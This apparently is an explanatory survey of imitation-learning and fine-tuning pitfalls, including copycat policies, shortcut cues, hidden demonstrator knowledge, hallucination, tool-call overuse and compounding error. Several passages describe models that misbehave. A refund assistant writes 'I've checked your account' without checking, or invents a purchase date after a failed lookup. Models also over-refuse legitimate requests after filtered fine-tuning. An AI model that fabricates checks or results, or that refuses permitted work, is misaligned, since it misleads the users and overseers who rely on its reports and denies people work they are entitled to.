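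*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies the most common version of this problem. Suppose a driver is already stopped at a red light when a video recording starts, waits for 60 frames, and then drives for 40. A rule that repeats the driver's previous action predicts 99 of the 100 frames correctly. It fails only when the light turns green, which is the one decision in the recording. A car that follows this rule never sets off, because its own previous action is always to brake.

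The team cloned policies for six simulated robots. They hid velocities, so a policy needed two successive frames to judge movement, but those frames also revealed the previous action. The team measured how well a separate network could predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. For the one-legged Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the cloned policy and 0.0086 for the expert, so the clone was far more repetitive. All six clones were more predictable than their experts. A walking robot fell because its knee kept repeating the same movement, and some of the policies cloned for another robot never moved it.

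To discourage copying, Wen and colleagues trained an opposing network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to make that prediction harder. The opposing network also received the current action, so the policy could keep whatever the two actions had in common. The walking robot's average reward rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. The humanoid robot's reward rose only from 565 to 671, compared with 4,963 for the expert. In one version of the method, the error in predicting Hopper's demonstrated actions rose tenfold while its reward more than doubled, so choosing between the two policies by prediction error would have selected the worse one.

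An agent's transcript contains its earlier actions, so a language model trained on transcripts could learn to repeat its own previous actions. For instance, it might search again because its last three steps were searches.

### Separating the cue from the cause

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned π₀, a large pretrained robot policy, on two sets of recordings, each with its own camera position and instruction. When the robot received the second instruction with the camera in the first position, it often carried out the first instruction. During training, the camera position alone had been enough to determine which instruction to carry out. New demonstrations can break a shortcut like this by pairing the same cue with different actions.

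They measure such a link by the normalized mutual information between instruction u and viewpoint v. For two equally large sets with no viewpoints or instructions in common, it is

2 · I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

where I is mutual information, H is entropy and C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within each set, all in bits. With one viewpoint and one instruction per set, C is 0 and the link has its maximum strength of 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four instructions in each set, C is 8 and the link falls to a third.

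The researchers then added recordings of a third object, taken from both camera positions. These didn't include the test combinations, but they showed that the camera position didn't determine the task. The robot's success on the untrained combinations rose from 20 to 75 per cent, and people who watched it no longer saw it take the shortcut. Variety alone was not enough in a simulation, where raising the number of viewpoints from two to ten while giving each task its own viewpoint cut another model's success on new combinations to zero.

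*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that learned a shortcut based on conversation length. The model read a conversation between a simulated doctor and patient and decided after each answer whether to stop and let another model make the diagnosis. After SFT on ordinary examples, it became more likely to stop as the conversation went on, apparently regardless of what the patient had said.

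To build contrast pairs, the team found conversations in which the last question and answer raised the rate of correct diagnoses by at least 50 per cent. They replaced that exchange with one that left the rate below 30 per cent. The model learned to stop after the original exchange and continue after the replacement, although both conversations were equally long. In the three conversations the team plotted, the trained model's probability of stopping rose sharply just when the important information arrived. On new pairs, it chose correctly 84.9 per cent of the time, against 56.7 per cent for the original model.

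The full method also added written reasons to the demonstrations. On skin conditions, which were not in the training data, it still did better than the baseline of stopping after a fixed number of questions, though by a smaller margin than before. Ordinary SFT did worse than that baseline.

Paired situations can also guide RL, as in *StateAlign* (2026). For example, an agent may have to ask for a missing value in one situation but be able to act at once in the other. A frozen copy of the base model scores each token the agent writes by how much more probable it is in the actual situation than in the other. If a reply states that a value is missing but later assumes one, those two parts can get opposite scores.

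### Company policies with computed answers

Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, tested contrast pairs on a task much like the refund assistant's. Three of the four authors work at ThakiCloud, which publishes the model they tested, and the fourth is at Korea University. The company has kept its training data private, but the paper describes at length experiments that failed or were inconclusive.

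The model has 27 billion parameters and handles requests in Korean under a written company policy. It reads the policy, a list of tools, notes on the session and the customer's message, then chooses one of seven actions:

- answer from the policy
- ask for a missing fact
- ask the customer to confirm
- call one tool
- call several tools
- escalate to a person
- refuse

The team first tried to get correct answers by having two commercial models label realistic requests, but the two often disagreed. They then built scenarios whose answers a program could compute. Each scenario began as a set of hidden facts, such as whether a required detail was missing or whether the policy prohibited the request. The program checked its rules in a fixed order and returned one action and the rule that applied. Other language models turned the facts into a policy and a request without seeing the answer, and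 further models checked that a reader could recover the facts from the text.

The final test had 300 scenarios, including 30 contrast pairs. In a pair from the public version, a customer asks how a life-insurance claim is progressing. If the session notes give no status, the model should call a tool to look it up. If the notes say document review is in progress, it should answer. The rest of the text is identical, so it is clear what changed. But the policies are artificial, and a model could handle them well and still struggle with a real company's documents.

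Han and colleagues varied whether the model reasoned in writing before deciding and whether it gave its decision as a structured JSON object or a single token.

| New policies | JSON object | Single token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action, no reasoning | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| Correct action, with reasoning | 85.3% | 88.0% |
| Both cases in a pair correct, no reasoning | 46.7% | 36.7% |
| Both cases in a pair correct, with reasoning | 76.7% | 80.0% |

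Reasoning raised accuracy by 14.7 points in one format and 17.3 in the other, and had a larger effect on pairs. But on 2,800 requests of the kind it had trained on, the model scored 94.1 per cent with a single token and no reasoning, and 93.5 per cent with reasoning and JSON. A developer who tested only on familiar policies could have dropped the reasoning to save time without noticing any loss in accuracy.

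Without reasoning, the format made no detectable difference to overall accuracy. With reasoning, the two formats used different prompts, so the comparison is unclear. The team tried to fix this by giving both formats the same reasoning, but the instruction about format changed the reasoning. Its median length was 280 tokens when the model had to name a single action and 964 when the prompt did not specify an output.

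### What the contrast pairs added

The model might have needed to reason only because its training data had never shown it where these boundaries lay. To test this, the team added contrast pairs for three of the boundaries to the training data. For a control model, they instead added the same number of tokens of randomly chosen requests. They trained three copies of each model with different random seeds and added a small network to score the seven actions without reasoning.

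| Boundary | Random requests | Contrast pairs | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or call a tool | 64.3% | 81.7% | 17.5 (6.3 to 29.4) |
| Call a tool or ask for confirmation | 55.2% | 75.2% | 20.0 (5.7 to 34.3) |
| Missing information | 80.0% | 82.2% | 2.2 (−2.2 to 7.8) |
| Refuse or escalate (no pairs in training) | 66.7% | 71.1% | 4.4 (−3.7 to 12.6) |
| All 300 scenarios | 74.4% | 79.2% | 4.8 (2.0 to 7.7) |

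The pairs helped a great deal on two of the three boundaries they covered. On the third, the control model was already doing well. The team deliberately left out pairs for refusing and escalating, and found no detectable gain there. Both kinds of model recognized only 41 per cent of the requests they should have escalated. One would expect this pattern if each pair rules out wrong rules only at its own boundary, but with 45 test cases the interval also includes a moderate gain.

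The results varied widely between seeds. Overall accuracy rose by 9.0, 2.0 and 3.3 points in the three comparisons, and the share of pairs with both cases correct rose by 20.0, 0.0 and 6.7 points. Before testing, the team decided to count a gain on any of three main measures as a success only if its interval excluded zero and it either reached 8 points or cut errors by at least a fifth. Only the share of correct decisions on requests that needed a tool met this standard, rising from 60.2 to 70.1 per cent. Its gains by seed were 22.9, 5.9 and 0.8 points, so one training run accounts for most of the effect. The intervals in the table reflect the choice of test cases but not this variation between runs.

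The pairs also changed how often the model saw each action. Calling one tool was the correct action in 37.8 per cent of the added contrast cases but 11.1 per cent of the random ones, so the model may have just learned to call tools more often. The team later trained another control on unpaired requests with the same mix of actions as the pairs. The model trained with contrast pairs still did better by 5.8 points on average, with differences of 9.7, 8.3 and −0.7 across the three seeds. The mix of actions therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gain, but these results don't prove that the pairing caused it.

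### Reasoning as a partial substitute

Han and colleagues then tested the same trained models with and without reasoning. In this test, the models output their decision as a token, without the added network, so the scores are not comparable with those in the previous table.

| Added training data | No reasoning | With reasoning | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 72.1% | 88.7% | 16.6 points |
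| Contrast pairs | 75.2% | 86.9% | 11.7 points |

Training on pairs raised the score by 3.1 points when the model had to decide at once, but had no detectable effect when it could reason first. Reasoning first therefore raised the score by 4.9 points less after training on pairs (interval 1.7 to 8.1). The difference had the same sign for all three seeds (7.7, 2.0 and 5.0 points). A ceiling on the scores could explain part of it, since no version of the model exceeded 88.7 per cent on this test, but the team estimates that this would account for at most 3.1 of the 4.9 points.

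The team repeated the analysis after open-weight models rewrote the scenarios for public release. Reasoning again helped, by 21.8 points in the single-token format. Without reasoning, contrast pairs raised overall accuracy by 7.7 points over random requests. But the finding that pairs reduce the value of reasoning did not replicate. The difference shrank to 3.4 points, and its interval just included zero. The new test was also easier, because only 248 of the 300 scenarios passed the checks on the rewritten text. The team also made the new test after seeing the original results.

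## When the demonstrator knows something the model does not

Contrast pairs can correct a model that relies on the wrong fact in its input, but only if the input also contains the right fact. Demonstrators often act on facts that the training data leave out, such as a warning on a screen or something they remember. A model that minimizes the log loss then takes each action about as often as the demonstrator did, but not on the right occasions.

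### A light the camera cannot see

A standard example in research on causal imitation learning is a drone that films a motorway. Drivers brake when the brake lights of the car ahead come on. The drone records the position and speed of every car, but its footage doesn't show the brake lights. A policy trained on the footage learns how often drivers brake in each traffic pattern. When it drives, it brakes about that often, whether or not the brake lights ahead are on. More footage makes its estimate of the frequency more precise but doesn't help it brake at the right times. The dashboard light in de Haan and colleagues' example caused the opposite problem, because the network's input included a light it should have ignored.

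The same thing can happen in the refund data. Suppose the staff's screen shows a fraud warning on one account in five, and the shop leaves the warning out when it exports the file. For recent purchases, staff escalate every request with a warning and approve the rest. The model's best prediction for every recent purchase is 0.8 for approval and 0.2 for escalation, with an average loss of 0.500 nats. A larger model or a longer file can't reduce that loss.

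Out of 100 such requests, 20 have a warning. If the assistant picks its action according to these probabilities, it will on average refund 16 of those 20 and escalate 16 of the 80 harmless ones, so it will agree with the staff 68 times. If it always picks the more probable action, it will agree 80 times but refund every suspicious account.

Cloning can still succeed if the model sees something else that carries the same information. The drone does record the car ahead slowing down, so the policy can at least react late. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a complete condition for when behavioural cloning can match the expert's performance. The condition applies to a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To draw one for the refund assistant, a developer would need to know what the staff could see, which the replies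 alone may not reveal.

### A model's own actions as false evidence

Missing information causes further trouble in tasks with several steps, because an informed person's action is evidence of what that person knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not of what the expert knew.

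The model predicts well when the expert chooses the box. Before the expert acts, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty. If the model chooses the box itself, it picks one at random and again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 1/2. It makes this error because it treats its own guess as the choice of someone who knew where the prize was.

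Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. The two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a), if someone who knew θ chose a

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a), if the model chose a without knowing θ

The "do" marks an action that the model imposed. The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), which makes the choice of action evidence about θ. A model trained to predict recordings always includes that factor.

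Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. If the model pulls arm 3 and counts this as an expert's choice, the odds that arm 3 is the best rise sixfold against any other arm. If the arm then fails to pay, the odds fall to a third of that, which is still double what they were before the pull.

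The simulated runs fit this arithmetic. Arm 1 was the best in all of them. In one run of 20 rounds, a model that counted its own actions as evidence pulled arm 3 in 19 rounds and won only five times. In another, it settled on arm 2, and in a third it found arm 1. Models that left out the extra factor tried more arms early and were pulling mostly arm 1 by the end of all three of their runs.

Something similar could happen within a single refund reply. Suppose staff wrote "I've checked your account and everything is in order" whenever there was no fraud warning, just before approving the refund. The assistant can't check anything, but it will write the sentence 80 per cent of the time, because staff did. In the demonstrations, approval always followed that sentence, so after writing it the assistant approves the refund with near certainty, even though nobody has checked the account.

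Ortega and colleagues show that this bias remains however flexible the model and however large the dataset. They propose letting the model act and then having an expert who knows the hidden fact name the action they would have taken at that point. Recordings can't replace the expert, because if the model opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what happens next. A developer can't continue with another recording that begins with box 2, because the prize may have been in a different place. The bias becomes small if later observations soon reveal the hidden fact, as a customer's answer to a direct question might.

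### Demonstrators who see less

If the problem comes from what demonstrators know, one option is to hide some of that information from them. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues tried this in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), using a robot arm that had to push a shaped peg into a matching hole. People steered the arm using images from its cameras. For some demonstrations, software masked the hole, so the person couldn't see which way to turn the peg. The team then trained the robot on two shapes, a square and a star, and tested it on those and on two new ones.

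| What demonstrators saw | Demonstrations that succeeded | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Heavy noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

The training recordings contained the full images in every condition, so the robot, unlike the refund assistant, never lacked information. The conditions differed in the behaviour it copied. A person who sees the hole can turn the peg straight to the right angle. To copy that, the robot has to read the angle from the image, and training on two shapes teaches it little about how to do so for a third. A person who can't see the hole has to search for the fit, and a search can work for many shapes.

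Zisselman and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the cloned policy's expected shortfall from the best policy. The part that comes from meeting new tasks grows in proportion to

√(I / m)

where I is the information about the particular task that the demonstrator uses, and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Cutting I to a quarter therefore halves this part, as would demonstrating four times as many tasks. Another part of the limit grows if the blindfold makes the demonstrator perform worse, and the heavy noise in the table shows how much that can cost.

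Masked demonstrations are longer, so the robot might have benefited only from having more data. The team tested this in a maze game. Players who saw only their immediate surroundings took 51.6 steps on average, while players who saw the whole maze took 28.6. A policy trained on games with the whole maze visible still did poorly on new mazes, even with enough games to match the total number of steps in the masked ones.

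For the refund assistant, this suggests having staff write demonstrations using a screen that shows only what the assistant will see. To handle a suspicious account, they would have to ask a question or look the account up. The demonstration would include that step, so the assistant could learn it.

### Confident answers to questions the model cannot answer

On factual questions, the demonstrator often knows a fact that the model may not. Suppose a prompt asks who founded a small town's first newspaper, and the demonstrator writes down the name from memory. If the base model met this fact often enough in pretraining, the demonstration teaches it to report something it can recall. If not, the model can lower its loss either by memorizing the name or by learning to answer this kind of question with a name, stated confidently. Over thousands of such examples, it may well learn to answer confidently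 whether or not it knows the answer.

A better rule would be for the model to answer if it can recall the fact and otherwise say that it doesn't know. Whether a demonstration follows this rule depends on what the model being trained knows, which the demonstrator can't see. A confident answer can be a good example for a large model but a bad one for a small model that can't recall the fact. Saying "I don't know" can also be a bad example if it teaches a model to withhold a correct answer it could have given.

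John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a talk in 2023. The following year, Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect of new facts by sorting questions by whether a model could already answer them. As the model learned the unfamiliar answers during SFT, it began to get some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Researchers call such false answers hallucinations, and two papers from 2026 offer different explanations for them.

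### Removing claims the model cannot recall

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, edited the demonstrations to match what the model already knew. They took 3,468 prompts and answers written by volunteers and had GPT-5 mini break each answer into separate claims. For every claim that required knowledge, GPT-5 mini wrote five questions, and the base model, Qwen3-4B, answered each one twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. About 79 per cent of the claims passed. GPT-5 mini then rewrote each answer without the claims that failed, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

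The team fine-tuned the model on these answers and on several alternatives, then asked each version for biographies of 500 people. Software checked every claim against Wikipedia.

| Answers used for training | Refusals (of 500) | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| The base model's own answers | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Its own answers, keeping only verified claims | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
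| Original answers without low-probability claims | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Original answers without claims it could not recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Rewriting the training answers to remove claims the model couldn't recall raised the share of supported claims by 20 points, but the model refused half the requests and made about half as many supported claims overall. The biographies it did write each contained about 10 supported claims and 8 unsupported ones, compared with about 10 and 18 after ordinary SFT. Some of that improvement comes from leaving out obscure people, since the model refused mainly where the ordinary version had made things up.

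Becker and colleagues also report a combined score, which rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but it counts a refusal as fully supported, so a model that refused everything would score 100. The supported share and the number of supported claims are better measures. Removing low-probability claims raised the supported share by nine points with almost no loss of coverage, so more frequent refusal can't explain the whole benefit of changing the demonstrations.

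The model sometimes refused when it shouldn't have. In an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. On a set of questions, half of which contained invented concepts, it refused 79.1 per cent of the unanswerable ones, compared with 50.7 per cent after ordinary SFT. But a smaller share of its refusals were justified, 62.6 per cent compared with 67.7 per cent after ordinary SFT.

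The rewritten answers included refusals, which could have taught the model to refuse regardless of what it knew. In a further experiment, the team controlled for this by training three models on the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, along with 1,777 answers. The models' training data differed only in which knowledge-dependent claims stayed in those answers.

| Claims the base model could recall | Refusals (of 500) | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
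|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

This is the best evidence for Schulman's argument. All three models trained on the same refusals, but only one learned to refuse often. The answers in its training data contained only claims it could recall, and refusals appeared where too few of those claims were left. The demonstrations therefore followed a rule that the model could apply by checking what it could recall. The other two models also trained on confident claims they couldn't recall, so their demonstrations didn't teach them to answer only with what they knew.

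The answers also got shorter across the three sets, from 16.5 claims per answer to 12.6, because the later sets contained fewer unknown claims. The experiment used only one base model and one dataset.

### New facts that damage old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, study a different error. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model got the same question right before fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer reliably and 8,000 it never got right, then tested it on other questions it had answered correctly before fine-tuning.

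In the first pass or two through the training data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and accuracy on the test questions peaked at 93 per cent. As it went on to memorize the unfamiliar answers, accuracy fell to 78 per cent. When the team left out the unfamiliar questions, accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent, so the drop came from the unfamiliar answers and not from fine-tuning on questions and answers in general.

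The team considered three explanations. The first is Schulman's behavioural explanation, that SFT teaches the model to answer whether or not it knows the answer. The second is that the model has limited capacity, so new facts push out old ones. The third is interference, in which learning about one thing changes what the model has stored about similar things.

For the comparison, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The training was otherwise identical, and the model learned every invented fact in both cases. With a million new facts, the assembled names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points from its peak. The identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million.

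The team then made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a place's name-like label with pieces of an identifier. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost after 10,000 facts |
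|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory predicts this ordering. Let k be the internal representation of a place and u the direction in the model's output that favours a particular country. One training step on a new place j, with answer a, changes the score of country y for an old place h by

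η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how closely two directions agree. The last factor is the overlap between the representations of the two places. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, its prediction for Milan also shifts towards Greece, because the two names have similar representations. An identifier overlaps less with Milan, so learning the same fact about an identifier shifts the prediction for Milan less. The formula accounts for the ordering of the four kinds of name but doesn't predict the size of the drop, in points, that each will cause.

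If interference is the cause, a developer can reduce it without removing the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of the model, which had learned only the question format. The model learned the new facts almost as well and lost about 2 points on old ones instead of 15. Training only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, also protected the old facts, but the model then learned almost none of the new ones. Both methods also helped when the model was trained on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, where it lost 1.7 and 0.9 points, respectively, instead of 7.4.

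### What each test rules out

Kaplan and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence against limited capacity, since the model stored a million facts about identifiers with little damage. It is also evidence against a purely behavioural explanation of forgetting, because both kinds of name were paired with the same number of confident answers. But it is still possible that the model learned a narrower behaviour, which is to guess a country for anything that looks like a place name. It would apply that habit to Milan more readily after training on Bergadena than after training on an identifier. The results for the intermediate names are also consistent with this explanation.

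The experiment doesn't test whether fine-tuning makes a model guess when it has never known the answer. The model had answered every test question correctly before, and no training example showed it abstaining. A model could keep all its old facts and still make up an answer when asked who founded a newspaper it knows nothing about.

Becker and colleagues' experiment has the opposite gap. A false claim in a biography might be a guess about someone the model had no information about, or it might replace a fact the model could recall before training. Removing unfamiliar claims would reduce both errors, so some of the improvement in accuracy could come from less interference. Interference does not explain as easily why the same 302 refusals led to 214 refusals in one model and 13 in another.

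Both explanations are therefore probably right, but for different errors. Confident demonstrations of unfamiliar facts make a model more likely to guess, and memorizing those facts makes it less accurate on similar facts it had already learned. To separate the two effects properly, researchers would need to test the same fine-tuned models on questions the models could answer before fine-tuning and on questions they could never answer, with the option to abstain on both.

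Training after SFT can also change how often a model abstains. Becker and colleagues tested public versions of OLMo 3 7B. The SFT version refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies. After preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the model refused 200, and after RL it refused 229. The share of claims that were supported rose from 30.7 to 51.8 per cent, and the number of supported claims also rose slightly.

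RL can teach abstention because the reward depends on whether the model's own answer is right. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average, so it pays to answer only if

p > c / (1 + c)

If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing is never worse than abstaining. A demonstrated answer doesn't contain this threshold, because its text is the same whatever the model's chance of being right.

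### When to call a tool

Tool calls raise the same question as factual answers. A model that can multiply 12 by 7 doesn't need a calculator for that, but it may need one to multiply two twelve-digit numbers. In Han and colleagues' policy test, a program could compute the right action from the facts of each case, but here the right action also depends on what the model can do unaided. A demonstrator with a better memory than the model will answer directly when the model should search, and a more cautious demonstrator will search for things the model already knows.

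Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with several kinds of RL in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*. In their test, When2Call, a model can answer directly, call a tool, ask the user for missing information, or say that the request is impossible. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen3-8B on 8,000 records of tool use and then continued with RL.

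Their reward takes into account how certain the model is. They measure certainty by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower when the model finds a text more probable. If m is the perplexity of the wrong decision minus that of the right one, the certainty factor is

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/0.1))

The model receives a reward of 3c for the right action, 2c for a near miss and c for anything else, plus rewards for the content of its answer and for completing the task. The right action receives 2.19 when m is 0.1. The same action receives 0.81 when m is −0.1, meaning the model assigns a higher probability to the wrong decision.

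| Training | Correct decisions | False direct answers | Unsupported tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.20% | 63.12% | 16.38% |
| SFT, then RL on completing the task | 43.75% | 9.34% | 75.43% |
| SFT, then RL with decision labels but no certainty factor | 31.43% | 27.14% | 65.50% |
| SFT, then RL with decision labels and certainty factor | 62.32% | 8.39% | 49.87% |

After SFT, the model usually answered directly when it should have done something else. RL that rewarded completing the task largely fixed this, but the model then called tools far too often. With the full method, the model made the most correct decisions, though it still made many unsupported calls.

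These figures don't show that RL is better than SFT at learning the same decisions, because RL started from the fine-tuned model and used labels that the SFT data lacked, for up to two important decisions in each record. Nobody fine-tuned a model on those labels for comparison. The labels also came from a much larger model that had read the whole conversation, so they didn't measure what the smaller model could do by itself. The last two rows of the table are a fairer comparison because they differ only in the certainty factor, which doubled the number of correct decisions.

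Ordinary RL on decisions can also make a model's confidence less informative. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the perplexities of right and wrong decisions overlapped by 34.5 per cent before training. After ordinary RL, without the certainty factor, they overlapped by 70.2 per cent because the model had become confident in its mistakes too. With the factor, the overlap was 35.3 per cent, and accuracy was 80.8 per cent, compared with 72.5 per cent without it.

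### Signals of need inside the model

To follow a rule based on its own abilities, a model needs some internal signal of what those abilities are. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, looked for such a signal in six models. They built tasks in arithmetic, factual recall and step-by-step procedures, ranging from easy to nearly impossible without a tool. Each model attempted every task without tools, and the researchers labelled the ones it failed as needing a tool. They then trained a simple classifier on 900 tasks to predict these labels from the model's internal activations just before it began its answer.

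The classifier scored between 0.89 and 0.96 for the six models. This score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen task that needs a tool above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. It also did well among tasks of similar difficulty, so it was doing more than separating easy tasks from hard ones.

The models made poor use of this signal. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models to use tools sparingly reduced both necessary and unnecessary calls. Asking them to reason first also had mixed results. It cut Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 83.1 to 47.9 per cent because the model described tool calls instead of making them. Sun and colleagues had more success when they used the classifier to choose the reply's opening sentence, which stated whether the model needed a tool. This removed 38 per cent of calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7 per cent.

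The paper's title goes further than this evidence. The classifier needed 900 labelled examples to find information in the activations that predicts failure, and some of that information may just describe the question, such as the length of its numbers. The result does show that SFT wouldn't have to create the signal from nothing. It would have to connect the signal to the decision to call a tool, using demonstrations that call one where this model would fail without it. Demonstrations recorded from another model or a person won't reliably match those cases.

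Needing help is also different from benefiting from a tool. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured both in seven models by comparing each model's score on a question with and without the tool. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote descriptions of 500 people, places and other entities, web search improved 44 per cent of the descriptions that had been weak or middling without it, but made 32 per cent of the good ones worse.

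When the models chose whether to search, Llama3.2-3B searched every time on this task and Mistral3.1-24B never did. Wu and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of the six open models. For most of the models, the classifier predicted whether the model needed help more accurately than the model's own statement did. Letting the classifier decide when Mistral3.1-24B should search raised its score from 0.70 to 0.79, but the same approach lowered its score on arithmetic problems with large numbers from 0.51 to 0.43. Classifiers trained to predict whether a call would help were much less reliable. The activations may reflect what a model can recall, but they contain little information about what a search engine will return.

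### Rewards that encourage too many calls

RL rewards a model according to its own results, but it can still teach the wrong rule if calls cost nothing. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, express the right decision as a comparison. With R for the reward for a correct answer and λ for the weight on cost, calling a tool is worthwhile only if

P(correct with tool) − P(correct without) > (λ / R) · (extra cost of the call)

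If the reward counts only correct answers, λ is zero, and any improvement justifies a call, however small.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a Python tool, using SFT first and then RL that rewarded only the final answer. During RL, the model's tool calls rose from 2.2 rounds per problem to 6.8. ReTool-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained in a similar way, called the tool about as often on problems it could usually solve unaided (3.09 times) as on harder ones (2.90 times). Access to the tool lowered its accuracy on the easier problems from 98.1 to 91.8 per cent.

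RL had the opposite effect in Hu and colleagues' experiment, where tool calls lowered the model's accuracy. Zeng and colleagues trained on hard problems, where Python often helps, and the models may have kept using it on easy ones.

A small penalty for each call reduced the number of calls. Zeng and colleagues kept a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but deducted 0.05 per call from the reward for correct answers. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time unaided, one call then increases its expected reward only if it raises accuracy above about 92.3 per cent. After further training with this reward, the 7-billion-parameter model made 1.7 rounds of calls per problem in tests instead of 5.1, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The 32-billion-parameter version made 1.1 rounds instead of 2.8, and its accuracy rose by 0.9 points.

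The team also reduced overuse without RL by training ReTool-32B on its own attempts. They had it solve practice problems many times and paired correct solutions that used few or no tool calls with ones that used many. Preference optimization on these pairs cut its calls by 82.8 per cent and raised its accuracy by about 3 points. The preferred solutions showed what ReTool-32B could do with few or no calls, which another model's recorded solutions can't show.

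## Errors in situations the demonstrations never reach

Demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a mistake, because a competent demonstrator makes few of them. Suppose the refund assistant must look up each order before it decides. Staff copied the order number correctly in every demonstration, so every lookup returned a purchase date. If the assistant then drops a digit, the software reports that no such order exists. A staff member would check the number and try again. The assistant was trained only on lookups that led straight to a decision, so it may well make up a purchase date and approve the refund.

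The second mistake is more likely than the first because the assistant was trained with teacher forcing and never practiced continuing after a failed lookup. An assistant that errs once in a thousand familiar situations might err half the time in this unfamiliar one. The invented date then stays in the transcript, and later steps build on it. Researchers call this compounding error.

### How fast the cost can grow

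Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of compounding errors can grow with the square of a task's length. Let T be the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the model's average error rate per step, measured in situations that the demonstrator reaches. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), give a short version of the argument. Suppose the model errs at step t with probability εₜ and is lost from then on. That error costs at most T − t + 1, so the total extra cost is at most

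T·ε₁ + (T − 1)·ε₂ + … + 1·ε_T ≤ T·(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = T²ε

The last step holds because the error probabilities add up to Tε. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the bound is 10 units. If each mistake added one unit and the model then carried on normally, the total added would be only 0.1 units.

The expected loss reaches the full 10 units only if all the risk falls on the first step, giving the model a 10 per cent chance of getting all 100 steps wrong. If the risk is the same at every step and the model never recovers from a mistake, the expected loss is about half the bound.

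| Steps | Errors do not compound | Equal risk at each step, no recovery | Quadratic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

### Asking about the learner's own situations

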